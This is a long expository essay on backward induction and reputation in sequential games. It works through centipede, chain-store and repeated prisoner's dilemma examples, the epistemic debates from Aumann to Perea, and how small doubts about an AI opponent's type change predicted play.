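# Backward induction when the other player may be an AI with unknown objectives

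## What does backward induction predict, and what does it assume about the other player?

Backward induction is a method for predicting play in games where the players move in turn and the game must end. The analyst starts at the last possible move, works out what the player there would choose, takes that choice as settled, and repeats this for each earlier move back to the start. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved games this way in 1944, in the book that founded game theory. Computer scientists know the procedure as dynamic programming, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the two as the same computation.

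Backward induction gives precise predictions by assuming that each player knows what the other wants and expects the other to pursue it without error at every remaining move. That may be a tolerable idealisation for two firms or two chess players. It is less clear how useful the predictions are when one player is an AI system whose objectives nobody can state with confidence.

### Sequential games and their solution

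*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) formally defines a finite sequential game by a set of players, a finite tree of positions, a rule for who moves at each position, and a payoff to every player at each end point of the tree. "Perfect information" means that everyone sees all earlier moves. A strategy specifies a move for every position at which the player could have to act, including positions that the strategy's own earlier moves rule out. Backward induction depends on this because players decide what to do now by comparing what would happen after each possible move, including moves that nobody ends up making.

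A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player can gain by switching. In sequential games, some Nash equilibria depend on a threat that would be foolish to carry out. The player making the threat loses nothing by it as long as nobody tests it. The economist Reinhard Selten therefore proposed a stricter standard. A subgame is what remains of the game from some position onward, and strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

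Backward induction finds these equilibria by starting at a position where every available move ends the game and choosing the best move for the player there. It assigns the resulting payoffs to that position, removes everything after it, and repeats until only the starting position remains. Apt and Simon prove that the possible runs of this procedure produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. If no player ever has to choose between equally good outcomes, there is only one.

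### A centipede game with six moves

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, introduced the best-known test case, now called the centipede game. In a six-move version, players A and B alternate, with A moving first. At each step, the player whose turn it is can take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with every pass. If B passes at step 6, both get nothing.

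Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on this game in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. The game came from an earlier experiment with people by Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. Let A be a person or a firm, and B the player who may be an AI.

Backward induction starts at the last step of the game, so the table runs from step 6 to step 1. The last column shows what the mover gets by passing, given the later choices in the rows above.

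| Step | Mover | Payoffs (A, B) if the mover takes | Mover gets by taking | Mover gets by passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | (60, 180) | 180 | 0 |
| 5 | A | (150, 50) | 150 | 60 |
| 4 | B | (40, 120) | 120 | 50 |
| 3 | A | (90, 30) | 90 | 40 |
| 2 | B | (20, 60) | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | A | (30, 10) | 30 | 20 |

Taking is the better choice in every row. In the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players take whenever they can, so A takes at step 1 and the game ends at (30, 10). Both players would be better off if someone took at any of steps 3 to 6 instead, but A would be worse off if the game ended at step 2.

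Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard than backward induction, but it also rules out the later endings. Suppose the players' plans led to a take at step 4. Then A, who passed at step 3, would have done better to take there, getting 90 instead of 40, so the plans were not in equilibrium. The same argument applies to every step after the first. But people mostly play differently. In the experiment, 164 participants faced this version, and games ended most often at step 2 or 3.

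### The chain store and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the centipede game the opponent might be too generous, while in Selten's chain-store game the opponent might be too aggressive. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the chain-store game these payoffs. A potential entrant decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets a, where a is greater than 1. If the entrant comes in, the monopolist can acquiesce, which gives the entrant b and the monopolist 0, or fight, which gives the entrant b − 1 and the monopolist −1. Because b is between 0 and 1, the entrant gains by entering if the monopolist acquiesces and loses if the monopolist fights.

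If the game is played once, the monopolist acquiesces after entry because it prefers a payoff of 0 to the −1 from fighting. The entrant foresees this and enters, since it then gets b, which is more than the 0 from staying out. In a second Nash equilibrium, the monopolist plans to fight and the entrant stays out, but this depends on a threat that the monopolist would not want to carry out.

Now suppose the monopolist faces N entrants in turn, each in a separate town, and each entrant can see what happened before. Backward induction predicts that every entrant enters and the monopolist always acquiesces, even though fighting the first few to deter the rest seems sensible. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the monopolist acquiesces and the entrant comes in. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that outcome and would only lower the monopolist's payoff, so it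 acquiesces there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. With twenty towns and a = 2, the monopolist earns 0 in total, compared with 40 if its reputation had kept everyone out.

The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the chain store game but needs one adjustment. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) gives each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets *a* and the cooperator gets *b*, where *a* is above 1 and *b* is below 0. (These are not the *a* and *b* of the chain store game.) The paper also requires *a* + *b* to be less than 2, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other.

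The players move simultaneously in each round, so the induction works backward by round rather than by move. In the last round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player therefore earns 0 over N rounds. If both had cooperated in every round, each would have earned N.

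### What the solutions take for granted

All three solutions assume that each player tries to maximise their own payoff, and that the players have common knowledge of the game and of one another's rationality. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Backward induction does not require the players to be selfish in the everyday sense. Suppose B cares equally about both players' money, and so wants to maximize the total, and A knows this. B still takes at step 6, since a total of 240 beats 0, and A still takes at step 5, since 150 beats 60. But B now passes at step 4, because the total will be 200 at step 5 and is only 160 at step 4. A therefore passes at step 3, B passes at step 2 (200 against 80), and A passes at step 1. The game ends at step 5 with (150, 50). Backward induction works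 for either kind of B, but not when A doesn't know which kind B is.

Rosenthal used a simple game to show how much the prediction depends on what player 1 knows about player 2. Player 1 can accept x dollars or hand the decision to player 2, who then chooses either nothing for both players or a million dollars for player 1 and one dollar for player 2. Player 2 prefers a dollar to nothing, so by backward induction player 1 should turn down any x below a million. Rosenthal asked people for the x at which they would be indifferent. Most said that it depended on what they knew about player 2. When Rosenthal told them that player 2 was a very sensible person who would remain anonymous, they still named a figure below a million.

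According to Rosenthal, a later mover might depart from the backward-induction choice by mistake, because the full analysis doesn't seem worth the effort, or because the mover has a different view of what is rational. The players might also know that the real situation is less clear than the stated game and adjust for this intuitively. Rosenthal concluded that players should assign probabilities directly to each other's future moves and then work backward as usual, but offered no general rule for finding those probabilities.

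### Types, priors and beliefs

The more common approach goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in 1967 to treat uncertainty about the game as uncertainty about a fact within it. Each player has a type, meaning one possible version of that player, with its own objectives or its own fixed way of playing. Before play begins, chance draws B's type from a list, and only B learns the result. A's prior is the probability A assigns to each type on the list. Garrido-Merchán suggests that an AI agent's type is whatever it can observe at the start that the other players cannot, such as its capability, its goal or its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model).

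The list of possible types normally includes a self-interested type, which maximises its own stated payoff, as backward induction assumes. Others may be behavioural types, which follow a fixed rule regardless of the payoffs. In the chain-store game, Kreps and Wilson add a "strong" monopolist, who gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing and so prefers a price war.

Since a single hidden fact lies behind all of B's moves, an early move is evidence about later ones, and Bayes' rule governs how much. Say A starts with probability p that B always passes, and otherwise takes B to be self-interested. Say also that a self-interested B would pass at step 2 with probability s. If B does pass, the probability that B is the always-passing type becomes p / (p + (1 − p)s). With p at 10%:

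- If a self-interested B would never pass, s is 0 and A is now certain of facing the always-passing type.
- If a self-interested B would pass half the time, the probability rises to about 18%.
- If a self-interested B would pass every time, it stays at 10%. The two types are pooling, that is, acting alike, and A has learned nothing.

Game theorists call this running probability B's reputation. It depends on B's own strategy, s, and a B who wants to look generous has a reason to choose s with A's beliefs in mind. We therefore have to solve for beliefs and strategies together.

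Subgame perfection is little help when a player does not know the opponent's type, because that player's decisions rarely begin a subgame. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) provides the usual replacement. In a sequential equilibrium, every choice must be optimal for the rest of the game, given the beliefs of the player who makes it, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after a move that no type was supposed to make. The solution must still specify a belief there, and the analyst has some freedom in choosing it.

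### Four doubts about an AI

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025), which applies these tools to cybersecurity, uses a player's type to represent intent, capability, risk tolerance or strategic disposition. This notation is convenient, but it can hide important differences. At least four separate doubts can arise about an AI acting as player B.

A may not know the AI's objective. *AI Plays?* (2025) leaves the question "What is the payoff function of AIs?" to future philosophical discussion. For many purposes, it is enough to describe the objective with one number. Saponara and colleagues model a human player as maximising their own payoff plus δ times the other player's, with δ between −1 and 1. A self-interested player has δ = 0, and the B who maximised the sum of the payoffs had δ = 1.

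The AI may also follow a fixed rule. The standard example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Kreps and colleagues point out that no set of payoffs for single rounds, added up over the game, would make a rational player behave like this, because the rule ties each round to the one before. An analyst can still invent payoffs for the whole game that make tit-for-tat the best strategy, so whether to describe the AI as having an odd objective or following a rule is partly a modelling choice. The distinction still matters in practice because a player with objectives responds when the incentives change and a rule-follower does not. A also cannot be sure which rule or objective it is facing from the AI's product name. In the tests by Saponara and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly passed in the first half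 of the centipede game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from step 3 on.

Hostility could be treated as an objective with δ below zero. In the centipede game, B's moves wouldn't even reveal it, because a B with δ = −1, who cares only about finishing ahead of A, takes at every step, just as a self-interested B does. Hostility differs from other objectives because a hostile opponent can target A's beliefs. A strategy that is optimal for one set of odds over types can be a poor one for another, and an adversary may be able to change the odds. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) gives the example of a search game in which the expected odds over three types shift from 60%, 10% and 30% to 0%, 5% and 95%.

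Learning raises a different problem, because in Harsanyi's construction chance draws B's type once and it stays fixed. B can still revise beliefs about A during the game, since B's type includes how B responds to evidence. The construction fits less easily when B is a system that its developer retrains between games, because A's records of past play may no longer describe how B plays. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about training, that an agent can treat its opponents as part of a fixed environment only while their policies are frozen.

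Any of these doubts raises the question of whether a prediction is robust. A prediction is robust if it still holds when the assumptions about what the players want and believe change slightly, for instance when A moves one percentage point of probability from the self-interested type to some other type. A strategy is also called robust if it does well in the worst case. In the centipede game, taking at step 1 is robust in this second sense, because it guarantees A 30 whatever B turns out to be, while every other plan risks leaving A with 20 or less. This makes it A's maximin choice, the one with the best worst-case result. But the prediction that A will take at step 1 may not be robust, because a well-informed A might choose differently once there is a small chance that B is not self-interested.

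## What must each player believe about the other for the argument to work?

In the six-move centipede, A takes at step 1 because A expects B to take at step 2. B would take at step 2 because B expects A to take at step 3, and so on to the end of the game. Most of these expectations rest on further beliefs about what the other player believes. Game theorists have tried to state exactly which beliefs are enough for the argument to work. They disagree mainly about what happens to those beliefs once a player makes a move that the argument rules out.

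### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann gave the best-known answer in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1994, in print 1995). He proved that if the players in a perfect-information game have common knowledge of rationality, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. The theorem covers finite games in which no player has to choose between equally good outcomes.

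In Apt and Simon's model, a state of the world fixes both players' complete strategies, and each player knows only that the true state lies in some set of states. A player is rational if, at each position where they move, there is no other strategy that they know would give them a higher payoff from there on.

In the centipede game, the proof starts at step 6, where a rational B must plan to take. Rationality is common knowledge, so A knows this and, being rational, must plan to take at step 5. B can work this out too, and the same reasoning leads back to step 1, where A takes.

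In this game, the chain of knowledge can stop after four links, because A does better by taking at step 5 regardless of what B would do at step 6. A must be rational and must know that B is rational, that B knows A is rational, that B knows A knows B is rational, and that B knows A knows B knows A is rational. Bicchieri makes the general point in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* that the solution doesn't require common knowledge. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1994) looked for the minimum requirement in Aumann's framework when a separate agent makes each move. Each agent must know that the players are rational at later positions, but needn't know this about earlier ones.

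Aumann's definition also requires a player to be rational even at positions that the player knows play will never reach, which Aumann calls substantive rationality. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) showed that the argument works for the centipede game without this requirement. The players only need common knowledge, when the game starts, that each will choose rationally at the positions that play actually reaches.

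The proof runs in the opposite direction. Let m be the latest step that play could reach in any situation where the players have this common knowledge, and suppose that m is 4. Then in some such situation A passes at step 3 while knowing that B will take at step 4. A gets 40 but could have had 90 by taking, so passing is irrational, and it happens at a position that play did reach. So m can't be 4. For the same reason, it can't be 2, 3, 5 or 6, so A must take at step 1.

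This weaker condition is enough in some perfect-information games but not all. Even in the centipede, it is enough only if we judge each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann gives a three-move example in which both players pass at their first moves, although each is rational given what they knew at the start.

### The objection from surprise moves

If A passes at step 1 anyway, it is unclear what B should think. Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny raised this problem in the 1980s, and Ken Binmore used it to argue against Aumann. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, so the other players would then have evidence of irrationality, which they would be foolish to ignore.

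In the centipede, under backward induction, B should take after A passes, because A will take at step 3. But B has just watched A do something that a rational A would not do. Taking now gives B 60, while passing gives B 120 at step 4 if A passes again and 30 if A doesn't, so B does better by passing if B thinks the chance of another pass is above one in three. If A expects B to react this way with a probability above one in seven, A does better by passing at step 1 and planning to take 90 at step 3, so A's pass would have been rational after all.

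Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, point out that the objection only works if some player moves more than once. Suppose three different people, all with A's payoffs, make the choices at steps 1, 3 and 5, and B regards their choices as independent. B then learns nothing about the other two from the first person's pass, and should take. They construct a solution method that gives the backward-induction strategies when everyone moves once, but can allow other outcomes when somebody moves again. The independence matters more than the number of players. If a company ran a fresh copy of one AI model at each of B's steps, there would formally be three players in B's place, but the copies would share whatever made the first one pass, so its pass would still be evidence about the others.

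Aumann replies that the objection is unsound and that, in any case, it doesn't apply to the centipede result. The 1998 proof doesn't depend on what a player would do after a surprise. It starts from the last step that play can reach and shows that somebody should have taken the money one step earlier. Binmore does not dispute that the conclusion of such arguments follows from the premises. He objects that a theory can't explain why a rational player should avoid a deviation unless it specifies what would happen after one.

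Part of the dispute is about what "if play were to reach this position" means. Robert Stalnaker built a model in which common knowledge of substantive rationality does not lead to the backward-induction outcome, which apparently contradicts Aumann's result that it does. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that both are right because they read that phrase differently. To decide whether A would be rational at step 3, Aumann uses what A knows in the actual situation, where B may take at step 2. Stalnaker uses the nearest situation in which play does reach step 3, where A may have different beliefs about B. Stalnaker's reading is more useful to someone playing against an AI, because that person has to decide what to do after the AI has actually passed.

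### Certainty at the start

*Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (Ben-Porath, working paper 1992, revised journal version 1997) examines what follows if the players start out convinced of each other's rationality but can change their minds. Ben-Porath replaces knowledge with certainty, meaning belief with probability 1, which Asheim (1999) gives as one difference between this model and Aumann's. Unlike knowledge, certainty can be mistaken. If events prove a player wrong, Bayes' rule does not determine what the player should believe next, and the model allows any new belief that fits the moves so far.

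Ben-Porath describes several theories that the second mover might form after a surprise pass. With the payoffs of the six-move game, B could reason in any of these ways after A passes at step 1:

- A isn't rational and chooses at random, with even odds. Passing is then worth at least 75 to B (an even chance of 30 or 120), which is more than the 60 from taking.
- A is rational but thinks that B chooses at random. A will then pass at step 3 as well, expecting 95 from passing and 90 from taking, so B should pass now and take 120 at step 4.
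- A is rational and thinks B is too, but expects B to mistake A for a random player. A has then passed in order to take 90 at step 3, and B should take the 60.

All of these theories involve somebody's irrationality at some point, if only in what one player thinks another believes. That is unavoidable, because Reny showed that common certainty of rationality can't persist after such a pass. Ben-Porath thinks that once this certainty is gone, it is hard to argue that one theory is clearly more plausible than the rest.

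Ben-Porath's theorem identifies every outcome compatible with common certainty of rationality at the start. The procedure first removes each weakly dominated strategy, one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. It then repeatedly removes strictly dominated strategies, those for which some alternative is always better. In the six-move centipede, the first round removes A's plan of never taking and B's plan of passing at all three of its steps, and no further strategies are removed. So two players who begin fully certain of each other's rationality could end the game at any of steps 1 to 5. The people in the experiment, whose games ended most often at step 2 or 3, need not have doubted each other's rationality at the start.

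The theorem also allows fighting in the chain-store game. Later entrants may have been certain that the monopolist would acquiesce, but after it fights in the first town, they can conclude that it will fight again, so they stay out. A rational monopolist that expects this reaction loses 1 by fighting but gains *a*, which is more than 1, from the next town alone.

If the players are commonly certain at the start of the centipede that both are rational, however, A passes at step 1 only if A thinks it possible that B was certain A would take. Ben-Porath notes that A takes at once, in a centipede of any length, if the players are also commonly certain that each gives some positive probability to the other's true strategy and beliefs. The players also use their backward-induction strategies if they are commonly certain that any move might go wrong by accident, but only with a small probability.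 B can then treat A's pass as an accident and remain certain that A is rational. The probability of an accident must stay small at every later position, whatever has already gone wrong.

In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul consider common certainty of rationality the most natural assumption for games like these, even though it doesn't imply backward induction. Their view seems right for an AI opponent, because a person can be certain that a system will pursue its stated payoff and still be wrong.

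Dov Samet's 2013 work on common belief shows which of Aumann's results depend on the players' beliefs being true. If belief replaces knowledge throughout, common belief in substantive rationality still implies backward induction, because it covers A's plan for step 3 even when B doesn't expect play to get that far. The centipede result, which concerns only the positions actually reached, no longer holds. If B wrongly believes that A will take at step 1, then B's belief that A is rational at the positions reached doesn't rule out any action by A at step 3. Samet recovers the result by requiring the players' beliefs to be consistent with one another.

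### Two ways to revise a belief

If players can believe anything after a surprise, backward induction loses its force. Later work therefore adds rules about how they change their minds.

Under Andrés Perea's condition of common belief in future rationality, a player always believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, that they believe the same about everyone else, and so on, whatever anyone has done in the past. *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality* (Perea, 2014) gives an elimination procedure for finding the strategies that this condition allows. In the centipede game, the procedure works back from the end and leaves only taking. If B passes at step 2, A still expects B to choose rationally and take at step 4, so A takes at step 3.

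Under strong belief in rationality, a rule due to Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, a player must keep believing that the opponent is rational as long as some rational strategy could have produced the moves so far. If several explanations remain, the player chooses the one that credits the opponent with the most sophisticated reasoning. *The Logic of Backward Induction* (Arieli and Aumann, 2013) describes the main result, from 2002, that an outcome of a perfect-information game is consistent with common strong belief in rationality if and only if it is the backward-induction outcome.

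Under this rule, A considers at step 3 of the centipede whether a rational B could have passed at step 2. B could have, if B expected A to pass at step 3. B could have expected this even while believing that A is rational, because a rational A might pass at step 3 in the hope that B would pass at step 4. But a B who believes A is rational expects A to take at step 5, and so will take at step 4. A should therefore take at step 3.

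The rules agree here, but in other games they can lead to opposite choices after an unexpected move. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) gives an example in which player 1 can either stop and collect 3 or continue to a stage where both players choose at once. If stopping was predicted but player 1 continues, player 2 can treat the move as a mistake under belief in future rationality, and expect player 1 to choose sensibly from then on. Under strong belief in rationality, player 2 infers that player 1 is hoping for more than 3. Player 2 then expects player 1 to make a different choice in the second stage, which changes player 2's best reply.

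Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, make the contrast explicit by modelling a player's plan separately from the player's behaviour. After a surprising move, an observer can keep the original view of the plan and treat the move as a departure from it, or decide that the move was deliberate and that the plan must be different. The paper shows that backward induction follows if players plan optimally and act on their plans, always expect others to follow their plans from then on, and commonly believe in such planning and expectations at every point of the game. Becerril-Borja and Perea, in *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, propose an intermediate rule under which a player believes in future rationality and, to a limited extent, in the rationality of past choices.

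### An AI passes at step 2

Suppose A passed at step 1, thinking there was at least a one-in-seven chance that B, the AI, would pass too, and B then passed. A can take 90 at step 3. If A passes instead, A gets 40 if B takes at step 4, or can take 150 at step 5 if B passes. So A should pass only if the probability that B passes again is above 5/11, or about 45%.

A may read B's pass as an error. If B is self-interested and makes a mistake 5% of the time, passing is worth only 45.5 to A, so A should take. Belief in future rationality supports this reading, which is reasonable for a one-off slip. It is less convincing for software. If the AI passed because it misread the rules or has a flaw in how it plans ahead, it may well have the same fault at step 4.

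A self-interested B may also have passed at step 2, giving up 60 for a chance at 120 at step 4. This is worthwhile if B thinks A will pass at step 3 with a probability above one third. B has some reason to think so, since A has already passed once. If A recognizes this motive, A takes 90 at step 3 and leaves B with 30. Strong belief in rationality leads A to interpret B's pass this way.

Finally, the AI, B, may have a different objective, such as one that puts weight δ on A's payoff relative to its own. If B expects A to take at step 3, B passes at step 2 when δ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). If B expects A to take at step 5, B passes at step 4 only when δ is above 7/11 (about 0.64). An AI with a δ of 0.5 would therefore pass at step 2, which it values at 75 compared with 70 for taking, but take at step 4, which it values at 140 compared with 125 for passing. So even if A is sure that the pass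 at step 2 was generous, A shouldn't necessarily pass in return, because B may still take at step 4.

| A's reading of the pass at step 2 | B at step 4 | A gets by passing at step 3 | A's best choice at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off slip by a self-interested B | Takes | 40 | Take (90) |
| Calculated move by a self-interested B | Takes | 40 | Take (90) |
| B has a δ of 0.5 | Takes | 40 | Take (90) |
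| B has a δ of 1 | Passes | 150 | Pass |
| Persistent fault that makes B pass every time | Passes | 150 | Pass |

A only needs to estimate the total probability of the readings in which B passes again, not work out which reading is correct. That total is zero under both common belief in future rationality and common strong belief in rationality, because both treat B's payoffs as known and concern only how rationally B pursues them. An A who follows either rule takes 90 at step 3, even against an AI that would have let A collect 150.

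## How small a doubt about the other player overturns the prediction?

If A doubts from the start that B is self-interested, A may do better by passing, even at step 1. Suppose that before the six-move game begins, A assigns probability p to B being the type that always passes and 1 − p to B being self-interested. B knows its own type and p.

A positive p matters partly because B may really be the always-passing type. But a self-interested B may also pass to look like that type, hoping that A will then pass too. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that, because of such imitation, even a very small doubt can overturn the prediction in a long game.

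### The threshold in the six-move game

The doubt doesn't change the end of the game. A still takes at step 5, because passing to an always-passing B would leave A with nothing, and a self-interested B still takes at steps 4 and 6.

To justify passing at step 3, A still needs at least a 5/11 chance that B will pass again. Only the always-passing type will pass again, so A should pass only if it now assigns that type a probability q of at least 5/11.

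Step 2 is where imitation comes in. Suppose p is below 5/11, and consider what a self-interested B could do:

- If it always took, a pass would prove to A that B was the always-passing type. A would then pass at step 3, so the self-interested B could have had 120 by passing instead of the 60 it took.
- If it always passed, a pass would teach A nothing. A would take at step 3, leaving B with 30 when it could have had 60.

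Neither plan is an equilibrium, so B has to randomise. B will do that only if taking and passing give it the same expected payoff, which requires A to pass at step 3 with probability 1/3. A will randomise only if q = 5/11. If a self-interested B passes with probability s, Bayes' rule gives q = p / (p + (1 − p)s), and setting this to 5/11 gives s = 6p / (5(1 − p)).

At step 1, A can take 30 or pass. The total probability that B then passes at step 2, counting both types, is p + (1 − p)s = 11p/5. A gets 20 if B takes and can expect 90 if B passes, because taking and passing at step 3 are worth the same to A. Passing at step 1 is therefore worth 20 + 154p, so A should pass once p exceeds 5/77, or about 6.5%.

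With p at 10%, a self-interested B passes at step 2 with probability 2/15, and the games end as follows.

| Game ends at | Probability | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (B takes) | 78% | (20, 60) |
| Step 3 (A takes) | 14.7% | (90, 30) |
| Step 4 (B takes) | 4% | (40, 120) |
| Step 5 (A takes) | 3.3% | (150, 50) |

A 10% doubt overturns the prediction that A takes at once, but it doesn't produce much cooperation. Nearly four games in five end at the next step. A's average payoff rises only from 30 to 35.4, while a self-interested B's rises from 10 to 60.

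### How much of this is due to imitation?

If a self-interested B never imitated the always-passing type, a pass at step 2 would show that B was that type, and A could safely wait for 150 at step 5. Passing at step 1 would then be worth 20 + 130p, and the threshold would be 1/13, or 7.7%. Imitation lowers the threshold modestly, to 6.5%.

The persistence of the always-passing type matters more. If B were certainly self-interested and passed only through independent accidents, A would take at step 3, and passing at step 1 would benefit A only if B passed by accident more than one time in seven.

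Suppose A plans to pass at steps 1 and 3 and take at step 5. This earns 150 against the always-passing type and at least 20 against any other B, because the worst outcome is a take at step 2. So if the probability p that B is the always-passing type is above 1/13 (about 7.7%), passing at step 1 has a higher expected payoff than taking, however the remaining probability is divided among other types. A needs a theory of how a self-interested AI would imitate the always-passing type only when p is between 6.5% and 7.7%.

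Backward induction's prediction for step 1 holds for doubts of up to 6.5%, but its prediction that A takes at step 3 fails with any positive doubt about this type. Without imitation, a pass at step 2 would reveal B's type, and A should pass in return. With imitation, for any positive p below 5/11, the pass raises A's belief to exactly 5/11, where A has no reason to prefer either move. If p is one in a million, B passes at step 2 only about twice in a million games, but when it does, A's belief jumps to 45% and A passes with probability 1/3. If p is zero, A takes for certain.

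### Longer centipedes

In a version of the game with eight or ten steps, the pot still grows by 40 each time, and the last pass still leaves both players with nothing.

| Steps in the game | Threshold for p without imitation | Threshold for p with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.7% |

With imitation, A is willing to pass at step k only if the chance that B passes next is at least (2k − 1)/(2k + 5), assuming A expects to do no better at step k + 2 than by taking. This minimum is 1/7 at step 1, 5/11 at step 3, 3/5 at step 5 and 13/19 at step 7. The threshold for p is the product of these fractions over all of A's steps except the last, where A always takes. For six steps it is 1/7 × 5/11 = 5/77. Adding two steps multiplies this by 3/5, and adding two more multiplies it by 13/19.

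The fractions multiply because B imitates by passing just often enough to raise A's belief to the level A needs at the next step. The total chance of a pass is therefore A's current belief divided by that level, so B imitates more when the level is lower.

As the game gets longer, the new fractions approach 1, so the threshold falls more and more slowly. In this version, a doubt of one in a thousand is enough to make A pass at step 1 only if the game has at least 82 steps. The threshold would fall much faster if the pot doubled with every pass. Each fraction would then be 1/10, and the threshold would be 1% with six steps and 0.1% with eight.

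Long games also have a phase in which neither player randomises. With sixteen steps and p at 10%, a self-interested B always passes at step 2. Since both types of B pass, A learns nothing about which type it faces and passes again at step 3. Wolitzky's MIT teaching notes, *Lecture 9* (2024), give the general result when each player might be committed to always passing. However small that probability is, the players pass until the last few periods if the game is long enough.

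*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, uses the same idea to explain how people played the game in their laboratory. In the model's equilibrium, a small chance that the opponent is an altruist is enough for players to adopt mixed strategies in the early rounds. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994), explained why imitating an altruist can work even between two selfish players. If one player passes and seems altruistic, the other may pass once, planning to take a larger pot on their next turn. The first player can then take the pot before the other gets that turn.

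### A monopolist who might enjoy fighting

In the six-move centipede, B has only one useful chance to build a reputation before the game is nearly over, whereas the monopolist in the chain-store game has a chance in every town. Kreps and Wilson suppose that the entrants initially give probability p to the strong monopolist, who prefers fighting to acquiescing, and 1 − p to the weak one, who has the ordinary payoffs. They number the entrants backward, so entrant n arrives when n towns are left, including its own.

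In the last town only a strong monopolist fights, so the entrant gains *b* − *p* on average by entering, where *b* is the entrant's gain if the monopolist acquiesces. The entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*.

With two towns left, a weak monopolist might fight to keep the last entrant out. If p is below *b*, it can neither always fight nor always acquiesce, for the same reasons as B at step 2 of the centipede. It fights just often enough to make the last entrant's belief after a fight exactly *b*. The total chance of a fight is then p/*b*, and entrant 2 stays out if this is above *b*, which means p is above *b*². The same argument for three towns gives *b*³, and in general entrant n stays out if its belief is above *b*ⁿ and enters if it is below.

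This is again a product of thresholds, but every factor is *b* because every town offers the same stakes, so each extra town shrinks the entry threshold by the same proportion.

A strong monopolist always fights. The weak monopolist's full rule, when an entrant comes in with n towns left and the belief stands at p, is as follows:

- In the last town, it acquiesces.
- In an earlier town, if p is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, it fights for certain, and the belief stays at p.
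- If p is below *b*ⁿ⁻¹, it fights with probability (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)*b*ⁿ⁻¹). A fight raises the belief to *b*ⁿ⁻¹.

If the monopolist acquiesces once, the belief falls to zero permanently and every later entrant comes in. An entrant whose belief is exactly *b*ⁿ is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/*a*. This gives the weak monopolist an expected gain of 1 in that town, exactly offsetting the loss from the preceding fight.

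Kreps and Wilson work through the game with a prior of 1/10 and *b* = 1/2. The table shows the path on which the monopolist fights every entry.

| Towns left | Belief when the entrant decides | Entrant | Weak monopolist's response to entry | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | Stays out | Fights | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/4 |
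| 2 | 1/4 | Indifferent | Fights with probability 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Indifferent | Acquiesces | |

If entrant 2 stays out, the monopolist's reputation isn't tested, so the belief remains at 1/4 and the last entrant comes in.

In the twenty-town game with *a* = 2, the first seventeen entrants stay out, so a weak monopolist earns 34 out of a possible 40 before it has to fight anyone.

With *b* = 1/2, a doubt of one in a thousand keeps entrants out whenever more than ten towns remain, because ½¹⁰ is just under one in a thousand. For a doubt of one in a million, the threshold is about twenty towns. The threshold is higher when entry is more attractive. With *b* = 0.9, a one-in-a-thousand doubt deters an entrant only when at least 66 towns remain.

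A counting argument explains why the numbers stay so low. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. If the monopolist then fights, Bayes' rule multiplies its reputation, the probability that it is strong, by at least 1/*b*. With *b* = 1/2, each fight at least doubles this probability, and a probability that starts at 1/10 can double only three times without exceeding 1. The number of entrants who might test the monopolist therefore depends on the prior and on *b*, but not on the number of towns. As the number of towns grows, a weak monopolist's average payoff per town approaches *a* for any positive prior, but stays at 0 if the prior is zero.

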